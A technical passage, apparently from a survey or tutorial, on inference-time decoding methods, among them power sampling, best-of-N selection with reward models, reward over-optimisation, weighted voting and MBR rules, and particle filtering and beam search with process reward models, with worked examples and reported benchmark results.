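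On Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned model collapsed to very short answers. The power distribution itself can cause this. Suppose an empty answer has probability 0.001 and a million equally probable full answers share the rest. At $\alpha=2$, the empty answer's weight is $0.001^2 = 10^{-6}$. The full answers together have almost the same weight, so the empty answer appears about half the time. Talwar and colleagues argue that the other samplers avoid this problem because they don't converge.

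Some of the earlier results suggest that a better sampler can still beat simple selection. Zhou and colleagues gave low-temperature sampling about the same number of tokens as their own method and returned the sampled answer with the highest average log-probability. Their method scored higher in five of six cases. But it also found more probable answers than uniform cuts did, so it may just be a better search method. Neither this result nor the benefit of swapping between chains shows that a sampler has reached the power distribution.

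### When likelihood is a good enough reward

The covariance formula given earlier implies that raising $\alpha$ helps on a prompt only while correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Correct answers can have most of the total probability and still not meet this condition. In the earlier stock-reply example, good answers had half of the prior's probability, but each one was less probable than any weak answer.

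A reward can improve matters by changing the likelihoods that the sampler sharpens. Raising the reward-tilted distribution to a power gives

$$p_+(y)^\alpha\;\propto\;p(y)^\alpha\,e^{\alpha r(y)/\beta}$$

so it amplifies the reward along with the prior, including any errors in the reward. The table applies this to the stock-reply example at $\beta=1$, with the one wrongly scored output included.

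| α | Good answers from the prior | Good answers from the tuned model | Bad output from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 22% | 91% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 32% | 40% |

Even mild sharpening of the prior makes the results worse. In the tuned model, mild sharpening helps a little, but strong sharpening favours the bad output and the stock reply.

Measured gains on a reward-trained model have been small. Ji and colleagues' sampler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had been trained with GRPO, by 1.0 point on MATH500, 2.5 on HumanEval and 3.1 on GPQA. On the version without reward training, the gains were 10.2, 7.2 and 3.1 points. The smaller gains on MATH500 and HumanEval fit the view that reward training had already done much of the sharpening.

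Majority voting can also become less accurate even when the average chance of a correct sample rises, a result that Zhou and colleagues credit to Yang, Sun and Ma. Suppose sharpening raises the share of correct samples from 60% to 95% on one problem but lowers it from 55% to 45% on another, where all the wrong samples give the same answer. The average rises from 57.5% to 70%, but the vote now gets one problem right instead of two. Anyone who combines power sampling with voting therefore needs to measure the accuracy of the vote itself.

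## Using a reward model to choose among complete samples

Power sampling gets its reward from the model's own likelihood, while best-of-N uses a separate reward model. Best-of-N draws N complete outputs from the prior model and returns the one with the highest reward. Most candidates therefore look like the prior's ordinary output. The reward has no effect at N = 1, but as N grows, best-of-N approaches a search for the highest-reward output among all those the prior can produce.

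### How far best-of-N moves from the prior

Let $u(y)$ be the probability that a random sample from the prior has a lower reward than $y$. Best-of-N returns $y$ if one of the N draws is $y$ and the other N − 1 all score lower, so without ties its distribution is

$$p_N(y)=p(y)\,N\,u(y)^{N-1}$$

The KL divergence from the prior is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over the outputs that best-of-N returns. The $u$ of the winner is the largest of N uniform random numbers, and the average logarithm of that maximum is $-1/N$. This gives

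$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N\,\|\,p)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula is exact when no two draws can have the same reward. Otherwise, because text can repeat and rewards can tie, it is an upper bound. Breaking ties with an extra random number makes the formula exact for the joint distribution of the output and that number, and discarding the number can only lower the divergence. The bound is tight for long outputs with a real-valued reward, because draws rarely repeat, but it can be very loose for a checker that scores answers 0 or 1. If half of the prior's answers are right, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, but the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64.

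Best-of-N samples from a reward-tilted distribution with $\log u(y)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(N-1)$, where $u(y)$ is the probability that a random sample from the base model scores no higher than $y$. It therefore depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, while the usual tilt also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. For a given KL divergence from the base model, the usual tilt has the highest possible expected reward, but best-of-N comes close. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-100 raises the average reward by 2.51 standard deviations, and a tilt with the same divergence raises it by 2.69.

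Best-of-N also can't make any output more than N times as probable as it was under the prior, a safeguard that the tilt lacks. In the stock-reply example, a bad output with a prior probability of one in a million had a reward of 10, and the tilted distribution produced good answers at most 89% of the time. Best-of-10 produces good answers 99.9% of the time and returns the bad output about once in 100,000 runs.

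### How selection finds the reward model's errors

This safeguard weakens as N grows. Suppose 5% of the prior's outputs are good, and another 0.1% are bad outputs that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-N returns one of these bad outputs whenever the samples include one, which happens with probability $1-0.999^N$.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Returns a mis-scored output | Returns a good output |
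|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6% | 90% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 23% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 37% |

The share of good outputs peaks at 91%, near N = 77, but the reward of the returned output keeps rising, so someone who watched only the reward would miss the decline. This is reward over-optimisation, and it can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average. The reward model here misjudges only one output in a thousand.

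Small errors on every output do less harm. If each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gain in reward comes partly from noise and partly from higher quality. When the noise and the quality have equal variance, best-of-100 raises quality by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.5 without noise. Under these assumptions, average quality never falls as N grows, so if it does fall in measurements, some errors are larger or more systematic.

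Selection is riskier when the samples come from a model already tuned on the same reward. In the stock-reply example at $\beta=1$, tuning raised the bad output's probability to about 0.5%. Best-of-64 would return it in 28% of runs, compared with 0.006% when sampling from the untuned prior. Selecting with a different reward model helps, as long as the two reward models don't make the same mistakes.

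### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for large numbers of human judgments. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of those labels. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

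With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward under best-of-N followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. On this curve, if quality peaked at N = 30, the whole gain would be gone only at about N = 46,000.

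Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-N but used much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and the labels had no noise, so a proxy trained on real human choices could fail sooner.

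Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the attainable gain depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Any method with a KL budget of $K$ can then raise the average reward by at most

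$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The budget limits how far the method can move from the prior. The amount of comparison data sets a separate limit, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the others. This limit rises slowly with more data. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. For best-of-N, the theory suggests that the useful N grows with $M$, at a rate between $\sqrt M$ and $M$. But a real reward model can generalise to responses that no comparison covers, and the theory accounts for this only through $p$.

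Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close for the test to separate the two curves. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Replacing best-of-N with an approximate reward tilt over the same samples barely changed the fits.

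Reaching these peaks also requires finding the best N, which can be small when the reward model is weak. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) found that quality fell beyond N = 32 when the reward model had little training data. They also cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which quality fell beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

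### When best-of-N is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how much quality best-of-N can lose compared with a better policy $\pi^*$. The loss depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error on the prior's own samples, $\varepsilon$, and on how well the prior covers the outputs that $\pi^*$ would produce. They measure coverage by the average of $\pi^*(y)/p(y)$ over those outputs, written $C$. If $\pi^*$ samples from the prior's good outputs only, and these make up 5% of the prior, then $C=20$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most about

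$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

with rewards between 0 and 1. The $C/N$ term falls as more samples make a good candidate likelier. The other term grows because best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by up to N, which can multiply the average squared error by N as well. The best compromise leaves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the reward model's error is 0.01, that is the difference between about 0.046 and 0.01, before constants.

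Best-of-N does much better if $\pi^*$ never raises any output's probability by more than a modest factor, $C_\infty$. With N near $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$, it then matches the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. In the table above, good outputs are 5% of the prior, so $C_\infty=20$. If the mis-scored outputs have an error of about 1, then $\varepsilon\approx0.03$ and the formula gives an N of about 69, close to the true peak at 77. The theory leaves out a constant, so the close match is partly luck.

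To avoid depending on N in this way, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the exponential tilt with weights that grow only linearly with reward:

$$\pi(y)=p(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

The method first estimates $\lambda$ from N samples so that the probabilities sum to 1. It then considers samples in turn, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. For a fixed $\beta$, using more samples approximates the same distribution more closely instead of optimizing the reward more strongly. The method also needs fewer samples than the exponential tilt. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, rejection sampling from the exponential tilt can take on the order of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ samples, while the linear version needs on the order of 10, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

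The experiments compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism, using four reward models and Phi-3-Mini as the prior. Each table cell gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the prior, first for best-of-8,192 and then for InferenceTimePessimism.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6, 0.9 | −5.6, −0.7 | 3.3, 3.4 |
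| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1, 5.6 | 7.6, 14.3 | 15.4, 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1, 12.0 | 25.4, 24.5 | 41.7, 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1, 12.4 | 16.2, 21.1 | 21.7, 26.7 |

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. With OASST on GSM8K, selecting from N = 8,192 samples was worse than taking one at random, while the two largest reward models still gave substantial gains with that many samples. Most differences between the methods were within the margin of error, which was about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used its best $\beta$ but did not tune N. They expected small differences on these tasks because each answer is either right or wrong, which makes $C$ and $C_\infty$ equal for the best policy.

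### Voting and other softer rules

Other rules reduce the influence of a single high score because they also depend on how many samples agree. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem. Five reach the same wrong answer, and the reward model scores each of them 0.5. Two reach the right answer and score 0.9 each. The other three each reach a different wrong answer and score 0.2. In a second version of this example, the reward model mistakenly scores one of those three 1.0.

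| Rule | Result | Result with the mistaken score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Common wrong answer | Common wrong answer |
| Vote weighted by reward | Common wrong answer, 2.5 to 1.8 | Common wrong answer |
| Best-of-10 | Right answer | Mis-scored answer |
| Random draw weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, β = 0.2 | Right answer in 72% of draws | Right answer in 46%, mis-scored answer in 38% |
| Vote weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, β = 0.2 | Right answer | Right answer |
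| Reward plus 1.2 × share of samples that agree | Right answer | Right answer |

The result of ordinary weighted voting depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 0.4 from every score in this example would make the right answer win by 1.0 to 0.5 without changing the ranking of solutions. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no natural zero.

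Another method is to choose one of the N samples at random, with weights proportional to the exponentiated reward $\exp(r/\beta)$. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the selection probabilities, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the reward-tilted distribution. The method behaves like best-of-N when $\beta$ is very small and like ordinary sampling when $\beta$ is very large. With few samples, it also keeps best-of-N's safeguard of returning only outputs that were sampled.

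Using the same weights for a vote gives the method that Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*. They start from MBR decoding, which returns the candidate most similar to the samples on average, and replace the prior with the reward-tilted distribution. They can't sample from that distribution directly, so they reweight samples from the prior:

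$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,u\big(y^{(n)},h\big),\qquad w_n=\frac{e^{r(y^{(n)})/\beta}}{\sum_m e^{r(y^{(m)})/\beta}}$$

Here $u$ measures the similarity between two outputs. When $u$ is an exact match between final answers, the rule becomes the weighted vote in the table. The result converges to exact MBR under the tilted distribution as $N$ grows. In the example, the vote chooses the right answer in both versions when $\beta$ is between about 0.14 and 0.44.

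Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested the method with up to 256 samples on MATH-500 and the HumanEval programming problems, using models from the Qwen, Granite and Phi families. They scored each solution by averaging a process reward model's rewards over its steps. On MATH-500, the method usually matched or beat the better of best-of-N and ordinary weighted voting, though often by a small margin. On HumanEval, it stayed close to best-of-N, the strongest baseline. The reward models used there were trained on mathematics, so HumanEval also tested the method with a poorly matched reward.

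The weights can also help decide when to stop sampling. If each weight is $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, their sum estimates how many samples would be accepted as draws from the tilted distribution. The model keeps generating samples until this sum reaches a target. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one setting used a single sample on all but the hardest 15% of problems. The stopping rule gave no clear benefit with Phi-4, and on programming problems the number of samples was unrelated to difficulty.

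Jinnai and colleagues combine the two signals by addition. Their method, MBR-BoN, returns

$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\;r(h)+\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}u\big(y^{(n)},h\big)$$

With $\beta$ set to zero, MBR-BoN is the same as best-of-N, and with a very large $\beta$ it becomes ordinary MBR. The experiments drew up to 128 samples from Mistral and Dolly models and measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. A separate reward model, Eurus, scored the results on general instructions and on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. MBR-BoN beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings, but its advantage nearly vanished when the reward model used for selection agreed closely with Eurus. The gains can also be small. In another test, with reward models trained on 1,000 to 4,000 examples, its win rate against best-of-N stayed below 52%. Generating 128 samples took 134 seconds,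 and comparing them took another two.

They also tried adding $\beta\log p(h)$ to the reward instead of the similarity term. This selects the sample with the highest probability under the reward-tilted distribution, so it searches for the mode among the samples. It improved on best-of-N only marginally, possibly because a sample's log-probability was almost unrelated to its distance from the centre of the other samples. For choosing among complete samples, adding similarity to the reward helped more than adding likelihood.

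Neither MBR-BoN nor the exponentiated vote fully protects against a large reward error. A similarity between 0 and 1 can change a candidate's total by at most $\beta$, so MBR-BoN needs a $\beta$ above 8 to overcome a mistaken lead of 8 units. In the exponentiated vote at $\beta=1$, a sample with the same lead counts as much as about 3,000 ordinary votes.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) used learned quality measures to choose among candidate translations in three ways. They ranked the candidates by these measures, used the measures as the utility in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and combined the two by ranking first to narrow the candidates and then choosing with MBR. They reported better translations than with mode-seeking decoding, according to both automatic measures and human evaluators.

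### When the right answer is in the minority

Choosing the most common answer can discard a correct answer that few samples reach. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to pick the wrong one. With a reward model that always ranks the right answer highest, best-of-16 would find it 97% of the time. Choosing the sample most similar to the rest has the same drawback for open-ended writing, since an unusually good reply may resemble none of the others.

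In experiments by Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N was much more accurate than ordinary weighted voting. The researchers concluded from tests on other problems that this reward model was much stronger than the generator. A plausible explanation is that the reward model gave high scores to right answers that only a minority of samples reached, but the researchers did not count how often the right answer was in the minority.

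Their own method matched best-of-N there, but only because they had set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, a lead of 0.01 in average reward outweighs about 22,000 votes, so the vote is nearly the same as best-of-N. They used 0.1 for most other pairs. The method can therefore suit both strong and weak reward models, but the user has to find out whether theirs is strong or weak.

### Choosing N

The reward of the selected output rises with the number of samples, N, even if its quality does not. Choosing N therefore requires independent grades, as the earlier test of likelihood did.

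It isn't necessary to generate new outputs for every N. A developer can draw one pool of $S$ outputs per prompt, for example 256, and rank them by reward. If $q_k$ is the independent grade of the output in position $k$, the expected quality of best-of-N is

$$\hat Q(N)=\sum_{k=1}^{S-N+1}\frac{\binom{S-k}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}\,q_k$$

The fraction is the chance that a random subset of N outputs contains the one in position $k$ and none ranked above it. For N = 64 and a pool of 256, the top 16 outputs account for 99% of the weight, so people need to grade only those. Smaller values of N require grading outputs further down the ranking. The estimate becomes unreliable as N approaches the size of the pool, because it then depends on a single output per prompt.

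Plotting $\hat Q(N)$ and the average reward against $\log N$ shows where they diverge. The best choice is usually the smallest N whose quality is within the margin of error of the peak, since it takes less compute and makes errors less likely. As with decoder settings, the developer should choose N on half the prompts and check it on the rest. The developer can also use the same pool to test the softer rules. Jinnai and colleagues found that as few as ten prompts were enough to choose a $\beta$ that beat best-of-N, although they used the same judge to choose $\beta$ and to evaluate the final results.

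An average can hide rare but serious failures. If best-of-64 returns a mis-scored output 6% of the time, a test of 200 prompts should contain about 12 such cases. The quickest way to find them is to read the highest-scoring outputs. If they share a fault, such as flattery or padding, the developer can add examples of it to the reward model's training data. Until the reward model improves, a smaller N limits how often best-of-N selects those outputs.

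## Using a reward model to guide generation step by step

Best-of-N completes all N answers before scoring any, so it uses as much compute on an answer that went wrong in the first line as on a good one. A developer can avoid this by scoring partial answers during generation and continuing only the promising ones. But one wrong score can then remove a good answer early. The methods below differ mainly in how much they rely on each score.

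### One step of beam search and particle filtering

Reward-guided beam search keeps the partial outputs with the highest scores and drops the rest. Particle filtering draws the survivors at random, with replacement, so a partial output with a high score tends to get several copies. Each copy then continues with its own random next step.

Suppose four partial answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. A beam of width 2 keeps the first two and always drops the third. Particle filtering draws four times. If the chances are proportional to the scores, the third answer has a 0.7/2.6 ≈ 27% chance on each draw, and all four draws miss it 29% of the time. The last column of the table uses a softmax of the scores instead.

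| Score | Dropped by a beam of 2 | Dropped by four proportional draws | Dropped by four softmax draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | 18% | 23% |
| 0.8 | Never | 23% | 27% |
| 0.7 | Always | 29% | 31% |
| 0.2 | Always | 73% | 51% |

If the third answer is the only one that leads toward a correct solution, particle filtering keeps it 71% of the time and beam search never does. But particle filtering also drops the best-scored answer 18% of the time, which does only harm when the scores are right.

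Systematic resampling avoids much of this loss. It uses a single random number to place four evenly spaced points along the weights, so any answer with at least a quarter of the total weight gets at least one copy. In this example, it never drops the first three answers and drops the fourth 69% of the time.

### Particle filtering on mathematics problems

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, describe generation as a state-space model, the kind of model engineers use to track a hidden object from noisy measurements. The hidden states are the steps of an answer, which the language model writes one at a time. For each step there is an observation of whether the step is acceptable, and the process reward model's score $\hat r(y_t)$ serves as the probability that it is. The goal is to sample answers in which every step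 is acceptable:

$$\hat p(y_{1:T}\mid\text{all steps accepted})\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\hat r(y_t)$$

This is a reward-tilted distribution with $\beta=1$, where the reward is the sum of the logarithms of the step scores. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The language model writes a first step for each of N partial answers, called particles.
2. The process reward model scores every particle.
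3. The algorithm draws N particles with replacement, with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores.
4. The language model adds a step to each unfinished particle, and the algorithm returns to scoring until all the answers are finished.

The softmax doesn't match the formula, which calls for weights proportional to the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a softmax favours one particle over another by at most a factor of $e\approx2.7$, whereas proportional weights would eliminate a particle with a score of zero. Some of the method's tolerance for reward errors may therefore come from the reward's weaker influence at each step, rather than from sampling itself.

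Repeated scoring has the opposite effect because it counts much the same evidence at every step. In the experiments, the reward model gave the whole partial answer one overall score each time. An answer that scores 0.9 after each of ten steps gains a factor of $e^{0.3\times10}\approx20$ over one that stays at 0.6, whereas a single comparison at the end would give a factor of only 1.35. So the results below are evidence about a practical search procedure, which may be far from an accurate sampler for the formula.

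The comparison used a single 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Every method except greedy decoding generated 64 answers per problem. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500, then on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. DVTS is a form of beam search that explores several separate subtrees in parallel.

| Model | Greedy | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8, 0.0 | 46.6, 3.3 | 52.8, 6.6 | 59.6, 10.0 |
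| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9, 6.6 | 58.6, 10.0 | 65.7, 13.3 | 74.4, 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0, 10.0 | 82.6, 13.3 | 83.4, 16.6 | 85.4, 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6, 16.6 | 83.0, 20.0 | 85.4, 20.0 | 87.0, 23.3 |

Particle filtering did best in every row. On MATH500 it led DVTS by 6.8 and 8.7 points with the Llama models, but by only 2.0 and 1.6 with the Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. On AIME the leads were one or two problems. The savings in computation were also largest with the Llama models. With the 8B model, DVTS needed 128 generations to match what particle filtering achieved with 8.

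These figures may make particle filtering look slightly better than it is. Puri and colleagues chose the reward model and the scoring method by testing particle filtering on 100 questions from MATH500 itself. Counting generations also leaves out the reward model's compute. Best-of-N scores each answer once, while particle filtering scores it after every step. Without caching, for an answer with ten steps of equal length, the reward model has to process 5.5 times as many answer tokens under particle filtering.

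### Whether sampling tolerates reward errors better

Puri and colleagues explain their results by arguing that reward errors affect the mode of the approximate distribution more than its typical set. They don't prove this. They point out that the mode can depend on the choice of coordinates, but token sequences don't have that problem.

The claim is partly right, because sampling probabilities change gradually as the scores change, while the mode can switch suddenly. Suppose two answers should have probabilities of 51% and 49%. If the reward model gives the second answer 5% too much weight, that answer becomes the mode, but its share of samples rises only to 50.2%. The same thing happened with the mis-scored output in the stock-reply example.

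But a method that is insensitive to errors can still be less accurate. If two answers should have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the first remains the most probable unless errors in the reward model inflate the second's relative probability more than ninefold. A sampler returns the second answer 10% of the time even with a perfect reward model.

Sampling also offers little protection against an error that many answers share. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally probable under the prior and all have 20 steps. If the reward model scores each step of a wrong answer 0.90 and each step of a right one 0.85, wrong answers become $(0.90/0.85)^{20}\approx3.1$ times as probable as right ones, and 76% of samples are wrong.

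The experiments don't test the claim directly, because DVTS ranks partial answers by reward alone, while the mode in question also depends on the language model's probabilities. Puri and colleagues left out plain beam search because DVTS had outperformed it in earlier tests with more than 16 generations and the available beam search code was slower.

Particle filtering may also end with a search for the highest-reward answer. The algorithm returns all N particles, and Puri and colleagues don't specify how they picked one answer from them. A later paper with several of the same authors, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025), lists highest reward as the selection rule for particle filtering. If the earlier experiments also used that rule, their last step was best-of-N among the surviving particles, which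 is vulnerable to over-optimisation.

The later paper does compare particle filtering with plain beam search, using the same reward model and final rule. On four mathematics benchmarks with two Qwen2.5 models, particle filtering won four of the eight comparisons, lost three and tied one. No gap was larger than five problems out of 128. When AIME scores were averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles, particle filtering won three of four comparisons. It scored 21.6% to beam search's 14.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, but 4.5% to beam search's 7.4% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. The case for random selection over plain beam search is therefore much weaker than the comparison with DVTS suggests.

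### When early scores are too confident

Particle filtering can't bring back a partial answer once all its copies are gone, so strong scores in the first few steps can permanently eliminate partial answers that would have turned out correct. Giannone and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for 1,000-token partial answers with estimates of how often those answers ended up correct, and found that the scores were consistently too high.

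Overestimating every answer by the same amount would do no harm, because it leaves the softmax unchanged. Large score differences are harmful when nobody can yet tell which answer is better. Suppose two openings are equally promising, but one scores 0.95 and the other 0.5 at each of the first five steps. If the weights are proportional to the scores, their product favours the first opening by $1.9^5\approx25$ to 1. The second will probably be dropped, even if later scores would have corrected the mistake.

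Giannone and colleagues track this loss of variety with the effective sample size, $\mathrm{ESS}=1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. It equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. For four particles with weights of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, it is about 1.4.

Their remedy, entropic annealing, divides the scores by a temperature before the softmax. At step $t$ of at most $T$, the temperature is

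$$\tau_t=\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}_t}\left(1-\frac tT\right)$$

so it rises when a few particles dominate. A tenth of the way through, the four particles above have a temperature of 2.6, which lowers the largest weight from 85% to 49%. By itself, the formula would send the temperature to zero at the end and make the draws greedy. But the method applies it only during the first half of generation, and only when the ESS is at most N/2. Under those conditions the temperature never falls below 1, so the correction can only even out the weights. The method also uses systematic resampling.

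As described, the remedy would never be used, because putting scores between 0 and 1 directly into the softmax would keep the ESS from falling below 79% of N. The actual weights must have been more uneven, perhaps because the software converts scores to log-odds first.

Entropic annealing raised average accuracy on AIME in three of four cases with the Qwen2.5 models. The largest gain was from 19.8% to 25.1%, for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. The exception was the same model on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 21.6% to 21.0%. In all eight AIME comparisons, including those with Qwen3 models, the gain was larger when the average gave more weight to large particle budgets. This does not fit Giannone and colleagues' statement that the advantage is greatest with few particles.

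A second technique, look-ahead modulation, generates one extra step for each particle, uses that step's score to adjust the particle's weight, and then discards the step. This raised average accuracy by a further 0.6 to 2.2 points in all four tests on Qwen3 models, but it requires more generation.

In a separate test on AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B wrote up to 12,000 tokens per answer with its thinking mode off. Particle filtering scored 26.6%, slightly below best-of-N at 28.8%, but entropic annealing raised particle filtering's score to 38.9%. The same model scored 35.5% without search when thinking mode was on and the limit was 32,000 tokens. Training a model to reason at length can therefore bring much of the same benefit as search. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the effect of overconfidence but can't correct a reward model that is consistently wrong.

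### Beam search can fail with exact scores

Better scores would not solve every problem. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that beam search can need an enormous width even when it knows the exact value of every partial output. The value here is the average weight that the reward will give to the finished output if the prior model completes it:

$$V(y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:t}\big]$$

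It plays the same role as the look-ahead factor in power sampling. With exact values, a sampler can draw from the reward-tilted distribution one token at a time, because

$$p_+(y_t\mid y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{1:t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

Their first example uses the reward itself as the weight, instead of $e^{r/\beta}$. The prior is uniform over 40-bit strings. Every string that starts with 1 has a reward of $2^{-19}$, or about 0.000002. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last 20 bits are all 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise.

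A random string that starts with 0 has one chance in $2^{20}$ of earning the reward, so the average reward after a first 0 is $2^{-20}$, half the average after a first 1. The next 19 bits don't change either average, so every partial string that starts with 1 outranks every one that starts with 0 during the first 20 bits. After 20 bits there are 524,288 partial strings that start with 1, so any beam up to that width has dropped all the others. Beam search then ends with a reward of two in a million. The exact sampler starts with 0 a third of the time, and the values then guide it to the twenty final zeros, so its average reward is about 1/3. Adding two bits to the strings doubles the width that beam search needs.

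A second example shows the same failure with the usual exponential tilt and a $\beta$ of about 1/length. The possible rewards are 1, 1/2 and 0. Beam search always gets a reward of 1/2 unless its width is exponential in the length, while sampling averages about 2/3.

Beam search fails in these examples because it ranks openings by their average result. A safe, mediocre opening can have a higher average than one that rarely succeeds but can lead to the best output. If the score were the highest reward reachable from a partial output, beam search would find a best output at any width, including 1. The quantity $\beta\log V$ approaches this maximum as $\beta$ goes to zero, so a small enough $\beta$ also solves the problem in principle. However, developers often train process reward models on random continuations, so the models estimate averages. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search can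 also do better than sampling on other problems when the only goal is a high reward.

### Sampling errors add up, and backtracking can correct them

Sampling token by token works perfectly with exact values, but small errors in the values can accumulate. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the tokens are *a*, *b* and *c*, equally probable under the prior, and an output is valid if it contains no *c*. A correct sampler chooses *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, and exact otherwise. The sampler then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. An output of 10,000 tokens would contain about 5,238 *a*s instead of 5,000, which is almost five standard deviations too many, so the sampler's outputs hardly overlap with those it should produce.

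A delay in the estimates can be worse. If each estimate reflects only the tokens before the latest one, all candidates for the next token get the same score, so the reward doesn't influence the choice. The useful information arrives one token late, and the sampler would have to go back to use it.

Their method, VGB, does this by treating generation as a random walk on the tree of partial outputs. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it either deletes the last token or adds a new one, with weights

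$$\text{delete: }\hat V(y_{1:t}),\qquad \text{add }v:\;p(v\mid y_{1:t})\,\hat V(y_{1:t},v)$$

For example, suppose the current partial output has an estimated value of 0.4, and two next tokens, each with prior probability 0.5, lead to values of 0.1 and 0.3. Going back has weight 0.4, and the two tokens have weights 0.05 and 0.15, so the walk goes back two-thirds of the time. If the values were exact, the current value would be the average of the next two, 0.2, and the walk would go back half the time. It goes back more often here because the current estimate is higher than that average.

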